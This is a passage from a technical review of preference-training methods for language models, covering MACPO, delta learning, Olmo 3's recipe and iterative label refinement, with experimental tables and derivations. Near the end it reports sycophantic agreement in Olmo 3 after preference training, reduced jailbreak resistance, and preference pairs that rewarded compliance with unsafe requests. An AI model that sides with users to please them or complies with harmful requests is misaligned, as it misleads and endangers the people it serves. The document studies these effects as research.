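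Their version of self-rewarding training also differed from that of Yuan and colleagues. The student wrote two candidate answers to each question instead of four, and the description of the set-up does not mention the examples of grading that Yuan and colleagues trained on first. Zhu and colleagues found that small errors in a model's judgement can be enough to turn improvement into decline, and a student that had only learned to imitate a 7B model's answers may have been a poor judge.

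### What people and GPT-4o preferred

People also preferred MACPO's answers, so its lead is probably not just a quirk of one reward model. Lyu and colleagues drew 100 questions from each test set and hired people with undergraduate degrees to compare answers. Against self-rewarding training, MACPO won 80 and lost 11 of the comparisons on helpfulness, won 66 and lost 19 on harmlessness, and won 56 and lost 16 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rest were ties. When GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, MACPO's wins and losses on the three sets were 77 to 10, 72 to 12 and 44 to 18. MACPO also clearly beat the other methods that people or GPT-4o compared it with.

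These comparisons used the best-scoring version from each method's rounds. They are good evidence that MACPO outperformed the other methods, but they cannot confirm that self-rewarding training got worse in its third round or that MACPO was still improving.

Length may account for part of the lead. The paper prints seven methods' answers to a question about whether Bali is interesting to visit. MACPO's answer has about 115 words, and the others have fewer than 50 each. One example is weak evidence, but Lyu and colleagues do not report average lengths or correct for them. They also instructed GPT-4o to consider the level of detail when judging helpfulness. In the experiments with self-rewarding training and DRIFT, correcting for length removed much of the apparent gain.

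MACPO's advantage was less consistent on MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects including mathematics, coding and writing, for which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. MACPO scored 4.63, compared with 3.69 for self-rewarding training and 4.59 for RLCD. RLCD uses no teachers and no exchange of answers, and it had trailed MACPO by about 16 points on the helpfulness test. Much of the student's gain on the helpfulness test may therefore be specific to the kind of conversation in the training data.

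### Taking the method apart

Lyu and colleagues removed parts of MACPO to see which mattered. When the student's own answers replaced the teachers' as the chosen answers, the student's scores fell from the second round on. When the rejected answers came from the bad teachers instead of the bad student, the scores were much lower. Freezing the good teachers after their initial training also made the student perform worse.

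The results give fairly strong practical guidance for models like these. The student did better with its teachers' good answers than with its own, and better with bad answers from a bad version of itself than with the teachers' bad answers. It also did better when the teachers kept improving. The results don't establish whether familiarity is the reason.

The explanation fits the single-teacher results least well. With one teacher, the student still had unfamiliar good answers and familiar bad ones, yet its scores declined after the second round on all three datasets, so this combination does not prevent a decline by itself. With three teachers, scores did not decline within three rounds, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the greater diversity of the good answers.

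But going from one teacher to three also adds the perplexity filter, so an extra experiment kept the three teachers and chose among their answers at random. Without the filter, the average score was about 3 points lower in the second and third rounds, and the small gain in the third round became a slight drop, from 64.63 to 64.50. Three different teachers therefore seem to be enough to avoid a marked decline for three rounds, even without the filter.

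### Unfamiliar, or simply better?

In a random sample of 100 answers to helpfulness questions, Lyu and colleagues found that the teachers' answers were unfamiliar to the student but better than its own.

| Who wrote the answers | Student's perplexity | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (the student) | 9.80 | 37.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.87 | 42.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.95 | 42.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.00 | 42.31 |

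When the researchers replaced the teachers' answers with the student's own, they replaced good examples with worse ones. That alone could explain the fall in scores, regardless of how familiar the student was with the answers. They did not run a fair test, which would compare chosen answers of equal quality from the student and from other models.

MACPO's perplexity filter picks the *least* unfamiliar answer on offer. This makes it harder to accept that unfamiliar answers are valuable because they are unfamiliar, since we might then expect the student to learn most from the answers it finds hardest to predict. Lyu and colleagues note that among the teachers, lower perplexity went with higher reward, which would justify the filter. But the teachers differ by only 0.13 in perplexity and 0.63 points in reward, which are very small differences for a sample of 100. If the student's own answers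 are included, the relationship reverses, because they have the lowest perplexity and the lowest reward. Perplexity may help to choose between answers from similar sources, but it is not a general measure of quality.

The table also shows that the small "weak" teachers gave better answers than the large student at the start. The teachers had learned from answers that people preferred, while the student had learned from one of the teachers. Llama 2 70B is presumably the more capable underlying model, since it is nearly nine times the size of the largest teacher, though Llama 3 8B belongs to a newer generation. But in the first round, the student was learning from models that were better at the task than it was at the time.

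Lyu and colleagues assume that the bad student's answers are familiar to the good student because both began as the same base model, but they do not report the good student's perplexity on those answers. The bad student never changes, so its answers probably become less like what the good student would write as the rounds go on. By the third round, the rejected answers may contain few mistakes that the good student still makes, which could be one reason the gains stopped.

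A frozen source of bad answers also keeps chosen and rejected answers apart, which guards against signal loss much as the old negatives in Temporal Self-Rewarding do. This is another possible explanation for MACPO's success, and it doesn't depend on other models being unfamiliar.

The bad models also learned from 5,000 human-labelled bad answers per dataset, an advantage the other methods in the comparison do not seem to have had. This training makes their output worse in ways people had objected to. A developer could collect such answers for questions that people can judge. For tasks beyond human understanding, the method relies on a model's faults carrying over from the easier questions.

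### When an answer's source gives away its label

Using other models for the chosen answers and the trained model for the rejected ones has backfired in another study. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of making preference pairs on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its safety experiments used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the same two collections Lyu and colleagues used. After one round of DPO, each model answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. A reply with the worst rating counted as a successful attack.

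The table gives success rates for models trained on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, so lower is better.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people | Model's own | 64% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 50% | 33–69% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 1–29% |

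In the last row, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Models trained this way were the safest in all six cases. The source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can take a shortcut when its chosen and rejected answers come from different sources. If every chosen answer comes from GPT-4o, the model can satisfy the DPO loss by sounding like GPT-4o, without learning why one reply is safer than another. For these pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. The researchers could not find a single obvious feature that distinguished the two sides. For pairs with human-preferred answers, matching the average length of the two sides lowered the attack rate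 only from 51% to 49%, and removing stray formatting raised it to 60%.

The results depend on the measure. By a cruder one, based on keywords in the replies, pooling answers from eleven models and letting a reward model choose was the best or equal-best method for all six models. This still suggests that mixing sources is less harmful when a judge picks both the good and the bad answer than when the source determines the label.

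MACPO labels answers as good or bad entirely by their source, so its student could take the same shortcut. Three things may protect it. The bad student learned to write bad answers, so the answers differ in quality as well as style. The good student began by imitating a teacher, so its style should be closer to the teachers' than a 7B model's is to GPT-4o's. The loss also includes an imitation term. But Lyu and colleagues report average scores and pairwise preferences, which don't show how often the trained student complies with harmful requests. Until someone measures that rate, MACPO's high harmlessness scores are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

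### Later experiments with groups of models

No outside group appears to have published a replication of MACPO, and its results rest on one student model, Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023. Among the later work, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) is closest in purpose. It uses 3-billion-parameter models to improve models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and reports large gains over the untrained versions. However, its teachers and students are much closer in size than MACPO's, and it gets its training signal differently, from contrastive decoding, which compares models' predictions while an answer is being written.

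Two other projects suggest that groups of models can keep improving without MACPO's division between familiar and unfamiliar answers. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) started with several copies of one model. Some copies solved mathematics problems, and others criticised and revised the solutions. The group then voted on the final answer. Each solver trained only on its own solutions whose answers matched the vote.

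Over five rounds on a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with the small model Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral 7B. A single model trained on the group's correct answers peaked after one round and then declined. The solvers learned from familiar good answers and no bad ones, yet the group improved for longer than MACPO was run. They had a way to select good answers, and their separate training data kept them different from one another. The comparison with MACPO is loose, since a majority vote is far more informative in mathematics than in conversation, and the accuracy figures are for the whole group working together.

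*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different specialities. Two models compete to answer each question, and the other eight grade the answers. Grades from models that have won more contests count for more. All ten models then train with DPO on all the resulting pairs. The winning answer in each pair is the chosen one, so a model's chosen answer may be its own or a rival's.

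After eight rounds, the best model in the group scored 7.12 out of 10 on a test of following instructions, against 5.56 for self-rewarding training and 5.49 for SPIN. The advantage was small on some other tests. On a test of truthfulness, for example, the scores were 42.4% against 41.6% and 42.0%. Jiang and colleagues also used a validation set to pick the best of the ten models separately for each test. Still, their result fits the view that having several judges and several writers matters more than how familiar the answers are to the model being trained.

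### When models train on one another's output

Over repeated rounds, MACPO may slowly lose the variety among its teachers that it depends on. All three teachers learn from the same student's answers in every round, and the student learns from theirs. Vu et al. (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?*, found that such exchanges can teach models concepts missing from their own training data but can also make the models more alike on the tasks they share. If MACPO's teachers converge, three will eventually help the student little more than one would, and the student got worse when it had only one teacher. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how similar the teachers' answers became.

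Another risk is that selecting better training data for a model can make it worse. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's output. People curate this output by selecting some of it according to their preferences. Earlier work found that curation reliably helps a single model trained on its own output. With two models, the effect of curation also depends on the output that comes back from the other model.

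Let $\lambda$ be the share of curated data in one model's training and $J$ the model's score for alignment once both models have stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\langle g,\; S\,d\,\rangle$$

Here $d$ is the direction the curated data pushes the model's parameters, and $g$ is the direction that would raise alignment fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. The matrix $S$ describes how a push to one model changes as it passes back and forth between the two models. Even if $d$ and $g$ agree, $S$ can reverse the push, in which case more curation lowers alignment.

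An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose curation raises a model's helpfulness by 1 and lowers a quality that nobody is tracking, such as precision, by 2. The other model learns from this output, and its own output feeds back into the first. Through this loop, half of any shift in precision carries over, and helpfulness changes by 0.6 times the full shift. Precision settles at −4, because half of −4 plus the new change of −2 is −4 again. Helpfulness settles at 1 + 0.6 × (−4), or −1.4, whereas it would have risen by 1 without the other model.

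Zhang and colleagues' own two-dimensional example of the reversal is less convincing than it looks, because the two models would never settle at the point where the calculation applies. With their printed numbers, one eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is about −1.64, so a disturbance in that direction grows with each pass through the loop. The invented example above does settle, so the theorem's warning still holds.

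The researchers also produced a reversal in real image generators. They simulated people's preferences with a formula that favoured warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. They raised the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This made its images warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, the same change made the images less warm.

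Zhang and colleagues did not find a reversal in language models. They trained one small Qwen model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, using only data from the other model's side. Each model's score on its intended task hardly changed. The researchers fairly describe their experiments as stress tests that prove a reversal is possible, but the experiments do not show that it is common.

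MACPO has some of the features that would make a reversal more likely. The student's chosen answers all come from other models, and the teachers' chosen answers all come from the student. The theorem that guarantees the models will stabilize requires a minimum share of real data in every round, and MACPO's rounds contain no human-written answers. The frozen bad models preserve some information from people, but the theorem does not cover training on pairs.

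The image generators had opposite aims, however, while MACPO's models all learned from the same dataset in any one run, so a reversal is less likely in the published experiments. It could become more likely if a developer combined teachers with different priorities, such as one trained to be as helpful as possible and another trained to refuse anything risky. That mixture would add the variety that MACPO seems to need, but also the conflict that made curation backfire.

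## Delta learning: weak answers paired with weaker ones

MACPO's small teachers wrote better answers than the student did when training began. A very capable model may have no such teachers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it may not need them. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even if the better answer is no better than what the model already writes.

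Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, where preference training lifts the model above the level of the chosen answer $y_w$, even though that answer is no better than the model's current level. Imitating the chosen answer would therefore do harm or at best nothing.

Geng and colleagues tested this with single rounds of training. If it also holds over several rounds, developers could keep making useful pairs after a model becomes stronger than every available teacher.

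### Counting bold headings

In the simplest test, an answer is better if it has more bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained copies of it in several ways and counted the headings in each copy's answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
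| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings, because it usually writes more than three. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it write far more than it had before, even though no answer in the pairs had more than three. When both answers in a pair had the same number of headings, the model's use of headings barely changed, so the difference within pairs must have caused the increase.

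The result was also absurd, since the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. A pair gives training a direction but no place to stop. Detail, caution and friendliness are good only up to a point, and a model could overshoot any of them in the same way. (Imitation overshot too in one case, when answers with nine headings produced 24.6, so DPO may not be the only cause.)

### A model and its smaller sibling

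In the next experiment, the paired answers differed in general quality instead of headings. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts, and Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. The 8B model had written every chosen answer, so none could be better than what it was already able to write.

Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks. The experiment also counts against MACPO's claim, at least as a general rule, that good examples should come from other models, since this model improved with its own answers as the good ones.

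A pilot study had given a similar result with answers from older models, all weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. Training the 8B model to imitate the better answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer them to worse answers raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

### Matching Tülu 3 without strong models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full-scale training recipe, that of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). To make Tülu 3's preference data, its developers had a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. The grading alone cost about $10,000. DPO on these pairs turned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had so far learned only by imitation, into the next version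 of Tülu 3.

The simplified recipe keeps the same prompts and starting model but removes every strong model. One small model writes all the chosen answers, and the next-smaller model in its family writes all the rejected ones. There is no judge. With a 3B model writing the chosen answers, generating the data takes about 6% of the original computation.

| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after training |
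|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best run slightly outscored the original recipe, but it is not the cleanest test of the hypothesis because Qwen 2.5 3B was slightly better than the student on average and much better on a set of competition mathematics problems (63.1% against 31.2%).

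The run with 1.5B answers is a better test. The 1.5B model was ahead of the student only on those mathematics problems, where the student gained 8.7 points. That gain is about two-fifths of the student's total and could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B model was no better than the student on the other ten benchmarks, but the student still improved on eight of them and got worse on the other two, both coding tests.

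In all three sets of pairs, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so greater length does not explain these results. The rejected answers may have been longer because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

Labeling the larger model's answer as the better one was also good enough. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a few extra errors spoiled self-rewarding training. This method tolerates many doubtful labels because labels based on size do not depend on the student, so they cannot deteriorate along with it.

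### The plateau and the two failures

To find out how large the gap needs to be, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and they used these grades to calculate the average gap for each pairing.

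The student's final score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve. That data and the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models both have gaps beyond the point where the curve flattens, which may be why they worked equally well.

The quality of the chosen answers still mattered when they were much worse than the student's own. Pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5B model helped less than the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's, further improvement added little. Preference training with answers from a 3B model produced a larger gain than imitating answers from a 72B model, although the student had already been trained to imitate strong sources and may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

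Two datasets made the student worse than before training. Both used the 72B model for the chosen answers, and the rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, the chosen answers lost probability along with the rejected ones, a failure called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because pairing answers from the 32B and 14B models also uses two strong models and did not lower the student's score.

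### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is an arrow from the origin. It puts a point in class 1 if the point's direction from the origin is less than 90° from the arrow's direction, and in class 0 otherwise. Another arrow, $\theta^*$, gives the correct classes. If the points are spread equally in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and $\theta^*$. A model that is 36° off gets 36/180, or 20%, of the points wrong.

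The student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. On points where the teachers agree, the push towards one teacher's label cancels the push away from the other's. Averaged over all points, each step changes the student's parameter vector by a small multiple of $\theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and worse teachers' parameter vectors, scaled to length one. Even if both teachers' vectors point well away from $\theta^*$, the better teacher's is closer in direction, so the average step always moves the student partly towards $\theta^*$.

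The subtraction also leaves sideways movement, which comes from the teachers' errors. Training improves the student, at least at first, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with $\theta^*$. The sideways part of each arrow is $e$. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to $\theta^*$. The right side is large when the sideways movement pushes the student further in the direction of its existing error.

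Suppose the student is right 80% of the time, the better teacher 70%, and the worse teacher 60%. The left side is then about 0.10. If all three models err in unrelated directions, the right side is zero and the student improves. If the better teacher errs in exactly the same direction as the student and the worse teacher errs in an unrelated direction, the right side is about 0.38 and the student gets worse.

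Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so harmful alignment is rare. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly selected teacher pairs will improve the student.

However, the improvement can be tiny. With errors exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at 80.2%. If training continues, accuracy drops back below 80% and eventually approaches 57%, because the teachers' errors accumulate along with the useful signal. A second round with the same teachers would only move the student further along the same line. New teachers with different errors could help again, so in this simplified setting, changing the source of the pairs between rounds is better than reusing it.

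Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are not random, and a teacher and a student probably share many of them. Errors common to both teachers are less of a problem because they cancel in the subtraction. This may be an advantage of taking both teachers from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did.

### Is the chosen answer more important than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model but concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap between it and the rejected one. They used a reward model to score several answers to each prompt, then built datasets that varied chosen-answer quality and the gap separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening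 the gap with worse rejected answers, while keeping the chosen answers the same, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

In these studies, making a bad answer even worse soon stopped helping. The results differ on whether improving the chosen answer still helps once it reaches the student's level, perhaps partly because the studies used different measures. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval, which tests chat replies, while Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge and skill. On school mathematics problems, Pan and colleagues gained only 0.7 to 2.8 points from improving the chosen answers.

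Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would produce if it minimised its loss perfectly. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the chosen and rejected answers come from, and the two answers in a pair are independent, then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

They conclude that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen answers. This holds for SPIN when beta is at least 1. SPIN's update rule is the special case in which the rejected answers come from the reference model.

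But the formula allows a model to become better than its chosen answers if the rejected ones come from a weaker model. Suppose the student answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the model behind the chosen answers 60%, and the model behind the rejected answers 40%. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 for the chosen source and 0.67 for the rejected one, a ratio of 2.25. With beta at 1, the student's odds rise from 2.33 to 5.25, which means it is correct 84% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and the student would almost never be wrong. The same calculation, applied to answers full of headings instead of correct answers, accounts for the absurd result of the first experiment. Real training normally stops well short of the ideal endpoint the formula describes.

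If the rejected answers instead come from the student itself, its accuracy falls from 70% to 60% with beta at 1, and much further with a smaller beta. A developer whose teachers are weaker than the student should therefore pair the teachers' answers with still weaker ones, never with the student's own. Another option is to use the student's own answers as the chosen ones and reject worse answers, as Temporal Self-Rewarding does with answers from an old version of the model.

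### Wrong answers in reasoning tasks

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia. Pairing a 7B model's solutions with a 3B model's improved Nemotron's mathematics about as much as using solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, sorted into right and wrong. Training Nemotron to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse. Replacing the 7B model with stronger ones hardly changed Nemotron's mathematics but improved its performance on science and coding, which were not in the training data.

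In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues had a 4B model write all the solutions, then paired them in every combination of right and wrong final answers. The student's average mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever combination it was trained on. Even training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped, and slightly more than training it to prefer one wrong answer to another.

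The researchers take this to mean that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. They found that pairs with a large gap in reasoning quality were especially useful, and that training on the 5,000 best pairs could match training on the full set of 16,500. But the wrong solutions are unlikely to have been generally better reasoned than the right ones. Some of the benefit may come from preference training itself rather than from any gap in quality.

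### Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning to train Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that it released in late 2025. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The preference data covered 200,000 prompts for the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and 259,922 for the "Instruct" models, which answer directly. The Instruct data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged.

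Scores for a development version of the 7B Think model show what the pairs contributed.

| Model | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 35.1 |
| Student before preference training | 70.3 |
| Student after imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Student after preference training | 72.9 |

Preference training improved the student, while imitating the chosen answers made it worse, as the hypothesis predicts. The developers suggest that imitation did harm because the chosen answers were worse than the examples the student had already learned from. This is plausible, because those examples came from strong reasoning models and many had passed checks for correctness. But Qwen3 32B was well ahead of the student, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn from sources weaker than itself. The student also became worse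 at following precise instructions, with its score on one test falling from 79.7 to 75.2.

Tests on the Instruct model provide more direct evidence that contrast matters. The student began with an average of 51.9, and the previous generation's preference data raised it to 55.5. When the developers switched to better answer-writing models and a better judge, the average was 55.4. They suspected that all the answers were now good, so the two in each pair differed too little. Including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. The Qwen3 pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of data gave 60.4.

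This looks like signal loss, though the model trained for only one round and not on its own answers. Signal loss can evidently happen whenever the rejected answers get too good. A developer running several rounds would need to deliberately keep some poor answers in the training data.

Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further training sometimes lowered them, while scores on competition mathematics were still improving. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs like any other training setting. They also had to control length, since the larger Qwen model tended to write more. In about a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens.

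In July 2025, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* introduced an open 3-billion-parameter model trained with nearly the same recipe. The model's developers also paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, according to Interconnects' newsletter article *Olmo 3*.

The recipe can need careful adjustment. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), training on Olmo 3's pairs at first made the Instella model less accurate. Instella sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the problem went away when the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread the work evenly among them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when all the pairs came from the same two models, training steps of a commonly used size often did substantial damage, and steps one-tenth as large often worked best.

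### Unwanted differences

As in MACPO, labelling answers by their source means the student may learn unintended differences between them. Geng and colleagues' best recipe lowered the student's average score on six safety tests from 93.2 to 85.5, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 87.3. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

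Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the chosen answers came from the model that was worse on this trait. This cannot fully explain the drop in the student's resistance, because pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B also reduced it, from 90.1 to 82.0, even though the 3B model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B. The researchers suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts are partly responsible.

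Olmo 3 acquired a different fault, sycophantic agreement, which means siding with users to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B Instruct model did this more than twice as often after preference training. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of this increase, while training on only the pairs labelled by model size made the model more sycophantic than the released version. Tülu models trained on pairs labelled by model size also became significantly more sycophantic than the originals.

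Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found pairs in Olmo 3's preference data in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), they report that scores on tests of resistance to harmful requests fell after preference training. According to Ai2 (2026), the researchers traced part of the decline to pairs that encouraged compliance and discouraged refusal. A label based only on model size would let such pairs through whenever the larger model complied and the smaller one refused. Goodfire's method predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen, so developers could use it to find and change these pairs.

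## Iterative label refinement: when the judge is often wrong

MACPO and delta learning need no judge because they label answers by which model wrote them. More often, a person or a model compares the answers, but on hard tasks many of those comparisons will be wrong. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested several rounds of DPO when both the comparisons and the examples the model first learned from contained many mistakes. DPO helped little or made the model worse. Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the same kind of comparisons to correct the examples, then trains a new model to imitate the corrected examples.

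### Small models and hurried people as supervisors

To measure the damage from bad supervision, the researchers needed tasks with known answers and supervisors that often get them wrong. In most of their experiments, the supervisor was a small language model, as in Burns and colleagues' work on weak teachers. Ye and colleagues trained this model on correct answers, then had it answer new prompts. Its answers, including the mistakes, became the training examples for a larger student model. The researchers also trained a version of the small model as a judge, to distinguish correct answers from worse ones written by half-trained versions of the same model.

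| Task | Supervisor | Student | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct final answers |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct final answers |
| BIRD (database queries) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Queries that return the right result |
| SaferPaca (instructions, some of them unsafe) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Win rate against reference answers, judged by GPT-4o |

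The student began by imitating the supervisor's examples. This alone made it outperform its supervisor in all four settings, but it still performed far worse than the same model trained on correct answers, so preference training had plenty of room to help. In each round of DPO, the student wrote two answers to every prompt, the judge, which stayed the same throughout, chose between them, and the student trained on the resulting pairs.

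### DPO with a weak judge and with a perfect one

The paper's tables give accuracy round by round for one setting, GSM8K with the 2B supervisor and the 7B student.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on new answers compared with the original examples | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| cDPO, which allows for some wrong labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
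| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

These differences are small. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and DPO's fall of 1.8 points could be partly chance. However, Ye and colleagues also tried five variants of DPO, and all six methods scored lower after the fourth round than after the first. ILR's lead of almost four points in the third round is also harder to attribute to chance. In each of the other three settings, DPO again brought little or no gain, and ILR did better.

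Methods such as cDPO are designed for labels flipped at random. A small model's mistakes are more systematic. It may accept the same kind of faulty reasoning every time, and averaging over pairs will not remove that error.

The researchers then replaced the judge with an oracle that checked the student's answers against the correct ones. On GSM8K, DPO with the oracle improved the student, whether the student had first imitated all the examples, including the flawed ones, or only the correct ones. Flawed examples made DPO less effective, but DPO became useless only when the judge was also bad.

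### The dilemma over beta

Beta sets how strongly DPO holds a model to its reference, and an idealised case shows why a weak judge makes it hard to choose. Take a question with one right answer and one wrong one, and a judge that prefers the right one with probability $q$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If DPO minimised its loss perfectly, the odds that the model answers correctly would become

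$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model has picked up a mistake from its examples and is right only 20% of the time, while the judge prefers the right answer 60% of the time. Training raises the model's accuracy to 27% with beta at 1, and to 94% with beta at 0.1. On another question, the model may be right 80% of the time while the judge prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time. Accuracy then falls to 73% with beta at 1, and to 6% with beta at 0.1. A weak pull towards the reference (a low beta) turns the judge's slight preferences into near-certainties, whether they are right or wrong, while a strong pull limits that damage but leaves most of the model's earlier mistakes in place.

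Running more rounds doesn't avoid this problem. If each round uses the previous model as its reference and the judge's preferences stay the same, the exponents add up, so four rounds with beta at 1 produce the same result as one round with beta at 0.25.

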